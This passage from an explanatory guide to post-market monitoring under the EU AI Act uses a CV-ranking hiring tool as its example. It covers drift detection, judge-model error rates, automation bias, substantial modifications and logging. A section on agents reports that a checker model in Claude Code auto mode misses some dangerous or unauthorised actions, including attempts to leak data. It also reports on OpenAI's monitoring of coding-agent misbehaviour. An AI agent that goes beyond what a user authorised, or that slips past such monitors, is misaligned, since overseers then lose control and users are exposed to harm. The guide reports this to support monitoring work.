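Smaller faults take much longer to find. If the rate for women drops by one point, 192 women a year lose a place and the gap is 1.9 points, which a monthly check will rarely detect. Over twelve months the standard error of the gap shrinks to 0.4 points and the fault becomes obvious, but by then the 192 women have already been rejected. It makes sense to calculate the gap every month to find large faults early, and over the full year to find small ones that the monthly checks miss.

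Monthly figures are nearly useless for small groups. If 60 women over 55 apply in a month, the three-sigma band runs from 4.5% to 35.5%, so the tool could halve their chances and their rate could still fall within the band.

### Drift in applications and scores

A system can also get into trouble because its surroundings change. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between inputs and correct answers. Input drift is the easiest to measure, because the team needs only the applications and no correct answers. A widely used metric, which comes from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts applications into categories and compares the current share p of each category with its share q in a reference period:

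PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Suppose 50% of applicants used to have less than five years' experience, 30% had five to fifteen years and 20% had more. Now the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The first category contributes −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022, the second nothing, and the third 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041. The total is about 0.06.

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes this rule but advises readers to treat it with care. By this rule, the applicants count as stable, although the most experienced group has grown by half. The limits are also only conventions, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality metrics for medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2.

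Neither version of the rule accounts for the number of cases. With 3,333 applications a month, a shift from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 is practically impossible by chance. A chi-square test, the standard test for such shares, gives a value of 233, and anything above 14 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 months. With only 50 applications, the same shift gives a value of 3.5, which is unremarkable. A team can run this test alongside the index, or use the standard errors for PSI that *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives. According to the same paper, one small category can dominate the score. For example, a category that grows from 0.5% to 3% of applications adds 0.045 to the index, whereas one that grows from 50% to 52.5% adds 0.001. If a category was empty in the reference period, the index becomes infinite, so the team should merge very small categories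 first.

The employer in the example receives about 110 applications a day, too few for a daily PSI check. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard income data set without any drift, using ten categories and a threshold of 0.2. With 100 cases a day, PSI raised a false alarm on 29 of the 30 days. With 200 cases, it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more, on none. A weekly check of about 770 applications would avoid most of these false alarms. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another standard method, raised false alarms on fewer than 0.5 days out of 30 on average at every batch size.

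To detect output drift, the team should monitor the tool's scores rather than the overall shortlisting rate, because recruiters shortlist about one applicant in five whatever the tool does. If the average score jumps on the day of a software update while the applications look the same as before, the team should investigate the update first.

Neither check detects a change in what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the employer starts to accept vocational certificates in place of degrees. The CVs and the scores look as they did the month before, but the tool now ranks many suitable people too low. This error can be detected only by comparing the tool's output with correct answers.

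### When the true answer comes late or never

Few of a hiring tool's scores can be checked against outcomes. An employer may learn after a year whether the people it hired are good at the job, but it never learns how the 32,000 rejected applicants would have done. In practice, trained recruiters can instead re-assess a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the tool's score.

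The sample has to be large. Suppose the true error rate for women is 4.7%, against the declared limit of 3.5%. For that difference to equal three standard errors, recruiters must re-assess about 2,100 applications from women. At five minutes each, that is 175 hours of work, and at 200 applications a month it takes more than ten months. With a threshold of two standard errors, about 940 applications are enough. The team will get more false alarms, but the table above uses the lower threshold for this metric because a false alarm only requires a further sample, whereas a missed fault means that applicants are assessed unfairly.

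Checking the running total every month creates another problem, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a type of error margin that stays valid however often someone checks. It also recommends random samples with known selection probabilities. A team can then review more applications from a small group and still calculate a correct overall rate by giving those cases less weight.

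### What hospitals have learned about drift

Most of the detailed evidence on drift comes from medicine, where records are good and patients' outcomes eventually show whether a prediction was right. This evidence gives reason to be cautious both when an alarm goes off and when none does.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) analyses 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The average performance of a model that looked for 14 conditions stayed flat through the first wave, but a monitor that compared images and model outputs with earlier ones detected, after a delay, that the X-rays had changed.

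However, average scores can hide a drop in performance. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. Sample size also affected detection. With 500 images, the monitor never detected an increase in the share of male patients, but with 4,000 it did so once that share had risen by 40%.

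Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found harm that averages would have understated. They used the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Their monitor detected no shift due to COVID-19 at the aggregate level, although a 14-day window did show one in April 2020. Changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests affected the model's performance more for some patients than for others. For those with respiratory diseases, its ability to rank patients by risk fell by 0.12 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An upgrade to a third test produced no detectable shift.

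*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in real clinical use for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. In a system that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, the ranking score fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, worsened more. The calibration slope, ideally 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 over the same period and later to 0.71. Doctors who act above a fixed risk level would have treated the wrong number of patients as urgent. Across the four systems, true outcomes arrived between 24 hours and eight weeks late, but missing inputs and delayed data were visible at once. These data problems also tracked the decline more closely than patient demographics did. The study covers a single organisation and cannot prove causes, but similar checks are easy to set up elsewhere. The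 employer could count the CVs from which the tool fails to extract employment dates.

Alarms without harm are just as well documented. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) changed the internal representations of two X-ray models in ways that could not affect any output. A monitor of these representations raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers instead altered the images, for example with blur or noise, the alarm rate was 97% for the representation monitor and 52% for the output monitor. The representation monitor's alarms did not help predict how much less accurate the models' probabilities would become. Both models fell below the quality level the researchers had set beforehand, but two others that passed a separate quality check showed the same pattern. In those two models, the representation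 monitor also missed all six deliberate shifts in the outputs.

Drift can also affect groups differently. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from US veterans' operations in 2013 and tested them every quarter for ten years, on 1.7 million cases in total. Gaps in performance between Black and white patients, and between women and men, changed over time. Updating the models to keep overall performance steady sometimes closed a gap and sometimes widened it. The employer should therefore recalculate error rates for each group after any update to the CV-ranking tool.

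### The price of false alarms

Monitoring more metrics produces more false alarms. If a team checks 50 independent metrics every day at three sigma, each check has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, so the team should expect 50 × 365 × 0.0027, or about 49 false alarms a year. At two hours each, investigating them would take about 100 hours, but the greater danger is that people stop reading the alerts.

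Monthly checks would cut the number of false alarms to fewer than two a year. A four-sigma threshold would reduce it to about one even with daily checks, but the band for women's monthly shortlisting rate would then widen to between 16% and 24%. Statisticians often use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated false-alarm probability by the number of tests. Singh reports that it substantially reduced false alarms in the simulation, but the counts in the paper's detailed results are identical with and without it. The correction is sound in principle, but this experiment is not evidence for it. The employer would do better to start with a few metrics that correspond to entries in its baseline and to harms it could act on.

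False alarms do more damage if they trigger automatic changes. In the experiments of *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026), models that adapted after every alarm performed worse in nearly all cases when many of the alarms were false. On some data, even adapting after correct alarms led to more errors than using no detector. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review for laboratories, treats retraining as an option once the cause is known. It also recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. For the gap between women and men, a warning at 2.8 points (two sigma) could prompt an early look at the next month's data, and a result above 4.2 points could prompt an investigation and a decision on whether to suspend the tool.

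### Events too rare to measure

If a failure occurs at rate r, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. A rate below that limit could still produce the 40 harmful answers a year in the earlier example.

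To lower the limit to one in 10,000, recruiters would have to review 30,000 cases, three quarters of a year's applications, and find no failures. The calculation also assumes that they recognise every failure; if they notice only half, the limit doubles. The employer therefore cannot rely on sampling to find a rare but serious failure, such as revealing an applicant's religion. It should prevent the action technically where it can and test for it deliberately.

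### Rules and lists for language models and agents

A language model's outputs are free text, so the team must first decide what counts as a failure. It can write behaviour rules that a reviewer can check with a yes or no from the record of a case, such as "Every reason for a score refers to something in the CV" or "No output mentions the applicant's health". "The tool treats applicants fairly" is not such a rule, because two reviewers could disagree about whether the tool met it.

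The simplest alarm for an agent is a list of permitted actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example for a programming agent. The agent can edit files inside the project folder and take actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, without a check. A second model checks every other action against more than twenty rules on what to block, which have written exceptions. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. Anthropic removes broad permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code, but concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

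Sampled human review remains necessary, but people miss things too, especially when they are tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands. The researchers replaced one harmless command in each session with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting the automated alternative, so the exact figures may not apply to a recruiter who checks 20 cases in an unhurried hour, though the decline with fatigue probably does. Short review sessions help, and planting a few errors, as the Spanish supervisor's guide suggests for system users, would show how many real ones the reviewers are likely to miss.

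### How often a second model is wrong

A second model, called a judge by developers, can check every case, which no group of recruiters could. Its error rates depend heavily on the test, as the results for Anthropic's checker show. The table includes results from a stress test with deliberately ambiguous permissions, taken from a secondary source, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The checker also changed between some of these tests.

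| Test cases | Reported by | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | Anthropic | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Anthropic | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
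| 142 unauthorised actions in ambiguous situations | besthub.dev | 81% |

The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In the stress test, some actions never reached the checker because the agent's standing permissions covered them. Among those that should have reached it, the miss rate was still 70%.

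False alarms are less common, at 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but they can still outnumber correct alarms because most actions are harmless. If ten in 10,000 actions are dangerous, a checker with these error rates catches about eight and blocks about 40 harmless ones. Five out of six alarms are then false, and the team needs to allow for this when planning reviewers' time.

Many studies report how often a judge agrees with people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of decisions about rule violations, and the raters agreed with one another on 88.9%. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports 92.2% agreement on whether agents had noticed an inherited error, across 245 runs. These rates are good, but they are weak evidence that a judge can catch rare faults. If the tool misjudged 3% of applications, a judge that never flagged anything would still agree with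 the recruiters on 97% of them.

The share of real faults that a judge catches matters more, and it can be very low. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the judge built into a restaurant-ordering agent with a full human review of the transcripts. The judge caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations. The main cause was that its form had no category for a mishandled order or confirmation. The judge often noted these problems in its comments, but it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". The check that could block a release also didn't use the judge's scores.

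Long logs are also difficult to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges of coding agents with three human annotators on 200 cases. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on simple questions, such as which files an agent had read, but had difficulty telling whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log. Judges can also make one kind of error more often than another. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests answers on human rights, three judge models missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while another judge did the opposite. With the basic instructions, one of the three missed violations more often by at least fourteen to one.

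A team that knows a judge's error rates can correct for them with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Zhang and colleagues also discuss:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate)/(detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge flags 2% of the CV tool's written reasons, and flags 0.5% of the good ones. The true rate of bad reasons is about 1.9% if the judge catches 80% of them, and about 7.7% if it catches only 20%. If the judge flags nothing, as in the restaurant case, the formula cannot give the true rate.

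The employer has to measure the detection rate on its own system, because *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* concludes that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another. For the CV tool, recruiters could label a few hundred outputs, including some that the judge passed, and repeat this after each change of model. Measurement is hard in open-ended use, even for large developers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI, which uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents, cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour it misses in real traffic.

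### Complaints as a signal

Users sometimes notice a fault before monitoring detects it. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three infrastructure bugs. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

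Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a similar wave of complaints in the spring of 2026 to three product changes made in March and April. One change contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and the company's tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Each change affected different users at different times, so the reports looked like a general decline. Recording the date and software version for each complaint makes it easier to trace problems to individual changes.

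Complaints can be informal. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond in conversation. In the CV tool, a recruiter who overrides a score or moves a low-ranked applicant up the list gives the same kind of feedback.

The employer can set an alarm threshold for complaints, as for any other metric. If it normally receives four complaints a month about the ranking, eleven or more would occur by chance in about one month in 350. But a low count is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because rejected applicants seldom know how the tool scored them or how it treated anyone else.

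A single complaint can also give the team something new to measure. If an applicant says the tool penalised a career break, the employer can look up past results for everyone with a break of more than two years. If there were 2,000 such applicants last year, the standard error would be 0.9 points, and a shortlisting rate below 17.3% would be hard to attribute to chance. A lower rate might still reflect some other difference between the applicants, so the team should run the same CVs through the tool again with the break filled in and compare the scores.

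## Writing the monitoring plan and dividing the work

To follow up the complaint about career breaks, somebody has to find the 2,000 applicants concerned, run their CVs through the tool again and fix the tool if the scores are unfair. The employer, as deployer, holds the applications, but only the company that provides the tool can change the model. Article 72 of the AI Act gives the provider the larger part of the monitoring, and Article 26 gives the deployer a smaller part. The Act mostly leaves them to arrange how they share information.

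### What Article 72 asks of the provider

The company must set up and document a monitoring system. The current text published by the European Commission requires this system to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the tool's performance. A mailbox for complaints is not enough, because the company would only be waiting for others to find the faults. The company also cannot rely only on customers who answer its emails.

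The data must allow the company to evaluate whether the tool still meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. Most software firms already track uptime and customer satisfaction, but these figures cover few of those requirements. The company also has to know how often recruiters override a score, which is relevant to human oversight, and whether current applicants still resemble those in the tool's training data.

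Monitoring effort must be proportionate to the nature of the technology and the risks of the system. The provider's size is not a criterion, so a four-person start-up whose tool ranks 40,000 applicants cannot use its size to justify halving its checks. However, the 2026 amendments let smaller firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

Monitoring continues throughout the system's lifetime, a term the Act does not define. The natural reading is that the lifetime ends when the last customer stops using the tool. If the company stops selling it in 2031 and one employer uses it until 2034, the company still has to review the data until then. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the expected lifetime, and a licence that ends on the same date would avoid a later dispute about when monitoring can stop.

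Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, uses a hypothetical hospital to illustrate the problem. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a system from another vendor uses the estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ward system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because the risk classes no longer mean what they did when the ward system's vendor tested it.

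The CV-ranking tool could cause similar trouble if an AI scheduling assistant invites everyone who scores above 70. An update that lowers all scores by five points would not change the ranking or any accuracy figure in the baseline, but the assistant would stop inviting applicants who used to score between 70 and 75.

The monitoring must be based on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 9, requires the plan and a detailed description of how the provider will evaluate performance after release, so the documentation is incomplete without a plan, however well the tool performs. The company must therefore finish the plan before the first sale, when it has no field data, and some of the first version will be guesswork.

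### The template that became voluntary

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The Commission had planned to issue a voluntary template in 2026, according to its list of guidelines for that year, reprinted in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

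The European Union justifies the change in recital 41 of the amendments by arguing that uniform conditions should exist only where strictly necessary, and that providers can now tailor monitoring to their own organisation. This argument has some merit. The maker of exam-scoring software can have a teacher re-mark a paper within days, whereas the maker of a hiring tool seldom learns whether its tool was right. A form designed for one of them would include fields that the other could not fill in.

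The argument for uniform plans is that they would be easier to use and compare. Without a common format, an employer with tools from three vendors would receive three sets of tasks, each organised differently. An authority comparing those tools would first have to establish whether "3% error" means the same thing in each plan. According to Recital 40 of the same law, timely guidance reduces the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states. Common headings with a free choice of metrics would largely address both concerns. The voluntary template may have this effect in practice, because an inspector who knows it will notice what a plan leaves out.

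Makers of medical devices and other products under Section A of Annex I may have less freedom than the recital suggests. They can include AI monitoring in their existing surveillance plan, but under Article 72(4) they do so "using the template". On a literal reading, a device maker that chooses this option must use the template, even though it is optional for the CV company.

A company that wants to sell in January 2028 cannot sensibly wait for the template, which may leave it only four months.

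### What a sound plan contains

Medical-device law is a good model in the meantime. The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, required manufacturers to gather data "actively and systematically" seven years before the AI Act did, and is more detailed. Its Annex III requires a surveillance plan to contain indicators and threshold values, methods for investigating complaints, and tools for tracing devices that need correction. Manufacturers must also consider minor incidents and public information about similar devices. For the higher risk classes, they must update a written safety report at least once a year.

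The AI Act doesn't require such a yearly report or any thresholds, so the CV company has to commit itself to both. Watching similar products takes little effort but is easy to forget. If a newspaper reports that a rival's tool marks down foreign degrees, the company can test its own tool for the same fault the same day.

For each metric, the plan should state where the data come from, who checks them and how often, what threshold triggers an alarm, and what to do first when it does. It should also list what the company does not measure. For example, the company might write that it has no data on applicants with disabilities, so that a later reader does not take the absence of alarms to mean that the system works well for this group.

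The findings must then reach the people who can act on them. Suppose the tests show that filling in a career break raises an applicant's score by eight points on average. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring data, so the company enters the fault in its risk file, estimates how many applicants it affected and chooses a remedy. It adds pairs of CVs that differ only in the career break to its permanent test set, to catch the fault if a later update brings it back. It also corrects the instructions and the baseline. If the tool no longer conforms to the Act, Article 20 applies at once, and the company cannot wait for the release notes to disclose the problem.

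Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, which is meant to ensure that this work gets done even when the person who usually does it is away. The system consists of written policies and procedures, and it must cover monitoring after release, the management of modifications and the responsibilities of managers and staff. Under the amendments, it must be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation, and small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises may simplify parts of it. They must still reach the same level of protection.

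A European standard now covers this subject. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the European standards bodies dated 30 July, presents EN 18286:2026 as the first published standard in support of the Act. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October that the standard's reference had appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a provider that follows a standard listed in the Journal can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Here the presumption is about management, so a company could follow EN 18286 fully and still sell a tool that misjudges 4.7% of applications from women.

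### The employer's part

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the provider for the purposes of Article 72. The quality of the employer's monitoring therefore depends on the instructions. If they do not mention comparing shortlisting rates for women and men, the employer can argue that the AI Act did not require the comparison. The company should copy the employer's share of the plan into the instructions, because customers have no general right to see the technical documentation.

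The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to neglect, but a recruiter who must wait for three signatures cannot fulfil the duty to suspend a tool that may present a risk.

Suspension is less drastic if the employer has prepared for it. About 770 applications arrive each week, and reading them by hand at five minutes each takes 64 hours, or roughly the work of two people. An employer that has worked this out can borrow two colleagues instead of being tempted to conclude that there is no risk. The Act does not regulate when use may resume. Before resuming, the employer could insist on a written explanation of the fault and a clean result on a fresh sample. It should also reconsider the applicants it rejected while the fault lasted.

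Financial institutions subject to governance requirements under EU financial services law have a special rule. As deployers, they fulfil the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) by complying with those requirements, whatever the system does, so a bank that buys the CV-ranking tool can rely on this rule. But the rule refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so the bank should assume that it must still warn the provider and stop using the tool if it presents a risk. As providers, these institutions can integrate the Article 72 plan into their existing arrangements, but only for systems under point 5 of Annex III, which includes credit scoring. A bank that develops its own CV-ranking tool therefore needs an ordinary plan.

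### What the contract has to add

No article obliges the employer to send the company monthly figures. Article 72 only mentions data that deployers "may" provide. The company has good reason to ask for the figures, because one customer's data accumulate slowly. A customer that re-assesses 200 applications from women a month would need more than ten months to reach the 2,100 in the earlier calculation. Ten such customers would together reach it in just over one month, provided that their recruiters apply similar standards.

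The contract should specify what the employer sends and when: counts of applicants and shortlisted candidates by sex and age group, results of re-assessments, overridden scores and complaints. Counts are enough for most purposes, so the employer rarely needs to send CVs. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, allows deployers to process data on ethnicity or disability where this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but one of its conditions bars other parties from accessing the data. The employer would therefore have to run the analysis itself and send the company only overall results, for groups large enough that nobody can recognise an individual.

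In return, the employer needs advance notice of updates (for example, 30 days), test results for each group, a way to restore the previous version and a contact who is available at weekends. The employer should also promise to tell the provider about its own changes to the tool because, as Schnurr points out, the Act does not appear to require anyone who modifies a system to notify the original provider.

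The company faces the same problem with the supplier of the language model inside its tool, but here the Act does require a written agreement. Under Article 25(4), it must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the company needs to comply. The most useful clause is probably one that fixes the model version, since a supplier that replaces the model without warning changes the tool for every applicant. The duty to help a new provider does not apply to suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use of their system, but Article 25(4) has no such exception. Schnurr considers it unclear which rule prevails when such a system becomes a component of a high-risk one.

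### How well people notice errors

The plan relies partly on recruiters to notice wrong scores, but experiments give little reason to expect that they will. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, they classified only about 20% correctly, and the most experienced about 45%.

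Recruiters have the same weakness. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 recruiters assessed job applications with AI tools of different quality. Those with the better tool judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one, spent less time on each CV and more often simply accepted the tool's recommendation. A tool that is right 97% of the time may therefore be harder to oversee than a mediocre one.

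People can also adopt a tool's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. They were not professional recruiters and no real job was at stake, so the exact figure may not apply to the employer's office.

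One remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that participants followed wrong AI advice less often when the interface forced them to engage with the problem, for example by deciding first, than when it only explained the advice. Participants liked these designs least, so the employer should expect some complaints and could reserve the method for applicants close to the cut-off.

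Recruiters using a hiring tool mostly read the applications at the top of the list, so an overseer never sees a good applicant ranked 30,000th, whatever the interface. The blind re-assessment of a random sample can include such applicants, so it should be the main check in the plan, with everyday vigilance as a supplement.

### When a change creates a new system

A repair or update made after release requires a new conformity assessment if it is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the requirement applies even if only the current deployer will use the modified system, so an employer that retrains the tool for its own recruiters is not exempt.

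The boundary is uncertain. The definition covers changes that affect compliance, but Recital 128 includes any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Read literally, the recital would cover a great many updates. Schnurr draws on the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. Its test is whether a change goes beyond the original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. It treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. This approach is more workable, and the recital itself refers to the established concept in product law.

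Schnurr applies the rules to a retailer's hiring tool and concludes that a new purpose, new data and video analysis together would likely be a substantial modification. He leaves open whether smaller changes would be. The definition suggests the following answers for the CV-ranking tool.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The employer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, and adds performance reviews and video analysis | Very likely: the purpose, the data and the functions all change |
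| The employer extends the tool from shop assistants to every vacancy | Probably, if the company assessed it only for shop assistants |
| The company retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications | No, if it planned this and accuracy for each group stays within the stated limits |
| The employer changes the scoring weights or the cut-off in the settings | No within the range that the company assessed; possibly outside it |
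| The company replaces the underlying language model | Probably, unless the original assessment covered such a replacement and its effects |
| The company corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt, its standing instructions to the model | No, if tests show no effect on the scores |
| The company rewrites the prompt so that the tool also judges applicants' personality | Very likely: this is a new function with new risks |

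A new prompt can matter as much as a new model, and it can take only a minute to write. Schnurr writes that changes to filters and human oversight may also alter a system's risk. If the employer halves the number of recruiters who check the tool, the company should hear about it even though the software is the same.

The company can avoid many new assessments by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The definition of "substantial modification" has the same effect for other systems, because it covers only changes that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan.

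A usable entry for retraining would name the type of data, the interval, the limits on accuracy, the test before release and the condition for returning to the old version. "We may install a better model" is too vague to assess. The test must be large enough to show that the new version meets the accuracy limits. If the true error rate for women is 3%, the company needs about 4,700 applications from women for that rate to be two standard errors below the 3.5% limit. Labelling them takes about 390 hours at five minutes each. The company can reuse the test set for several releases, but it should replace part of it regularly so that developers do not end up tuning the tool to the test.

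The same limits have to apply during operation to a version that learns continuously from recruiters' choices, and learning should stop automatically when the tool reaches one. Otherwise the tool could learn to repeat a recruiter's prejudice between monthly reviews.

Small changes can add up over several updates. Suppose each quarterly update is allowed to raise the error rate for women by up to 0.2 percentage points over the previous version. After six updates, a rate of 3% could reach 4.2%. The company should therefore compare every release with the version it originally assessed. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but notes that these checks would add to the burden on providers.

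Testing a new version on some real applicants is also risky, because an authority may regard the test as the release of a modified system. The company can learn much of what it needs by having the new version score last year's applications, where the results affect nobody.

Schnurr also warns that too broad a reading would discourage companies from improving their systems. The concern is reasonable, although the series in which his paper appeared received support or input from companies that would gain from a narrow reading, including Apple and Microsoft. But the burden is easy to overstate, because the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself and, under the Blue Guide, need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

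### A one-page plan for the CV-ranking tool

The company owns the plan below and would copy the employer's tasks into the instructions and the contract. The Act does not set any of these intervals, and the thresholds come from the earlier calculations.

This plan covers version 1.0 of a CV-ranking tool, which ranks applicants for an advertised vacancy and is on sale from January 2028. The company's head of quality owns the plan, and the employer's contact is its head of recruitment. Each owner names a deputy.

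| Check | Owner | Interval | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions; scores for scanned CVs | Company: engineer on duty | Continuous | One case goes to the head of quality the same day |
| Gap between the shortlisting rates of women and men | Employer: HR analyst | Monthly, and over twelve months | Above 2.8 points, warn the company; above 4.2, the head of recruitment decides on suspension within one working day |
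| Blind re-assessment of 200 applications from women and 200 from men | Employer: two senior recruiters | Monthly | Two standard errors above 3.5%, draw a larger sample and inform the company |
| Drift in applications and scores | Company: data scientist | Weekly | Check recent updates first, then ask the employer about its vacancies |
| Complaints and overridden scores | Employer: HR officer | Record daily, review monthly | Investigate eleven complaints in a month, or one plausible complaint of discrimination |
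| Recruiters' alertness, tested with invented applications that contain planted errors | Employer: head of recruitment | Quarterly | If recruiters miss more than half, shorten sessions and repeat the training |
| Effects on the scheduling assistant | Company: product manager | Before each update to either system | No release until both systems pass a joint test |
| Changes to the model, prompt, filters or settings | Company: release manager | Before every change | Outside the planned limits, the head of quality and a lawyer decide whether a new conformity assessment is necessary |
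| Review of the plan, baseline and risk file | Company: head of quality, with the employer | Every six months, and after each investigation | Unresolved risks go to the managing director |

The monthly re-assessment alone takes about 33 hours of recruiters' time. A recruiter who suspects a risk tells the head of recruitment the same day, and the head of recruitment can suspend the tool without asking anyone. If there is reason to consider that the tool presents a risk, the head of recruitment informs the company and the authority without undue delay, while the head of quality starts the company's investigation and any reports it must make. Either the company or the employer can stop the tool alone, but the employer restarts it only when both have signed.

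## What to record in the logs

Most checks in the plan depend on data that the tool has to record automatically. The HR analyst can compare shortlisting rates only if the tool keeps each score and each recruiter's decision, and nobody can trace a wave of complaints to an update unless every score is logged with a version number. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to create such logs, but it specifies their contents for only one kind of system, so the CV company has to choose the fields itself. It should do so before the first sale, because it cannot recover events the tool never recorded.

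### What Article 12 requires

A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that the logs be able to capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The version of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the same wording with the new start dates, so the 2026 amendments seem to have postponed the duty without changing it.

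Substantial modification is easy to overlook. If someone edits the CV-ranking tool's prompt, the rankings may change, but a log that contains only scores will not show the edit. The tool should therefore log every change to its model, prompt, filters and settings, along with the person who made it.

Read literally, Article 12 only concerns what a system is able to do, so a tool that can keep logs would arguably comply even if the employer using it had switched logging off. But the employer could then hardly monitor the tool as Article 26 requires, and the company supplying it would lose much of the data it needs under Article 72. The simplest solution is a logging function that customers cannot switch off.

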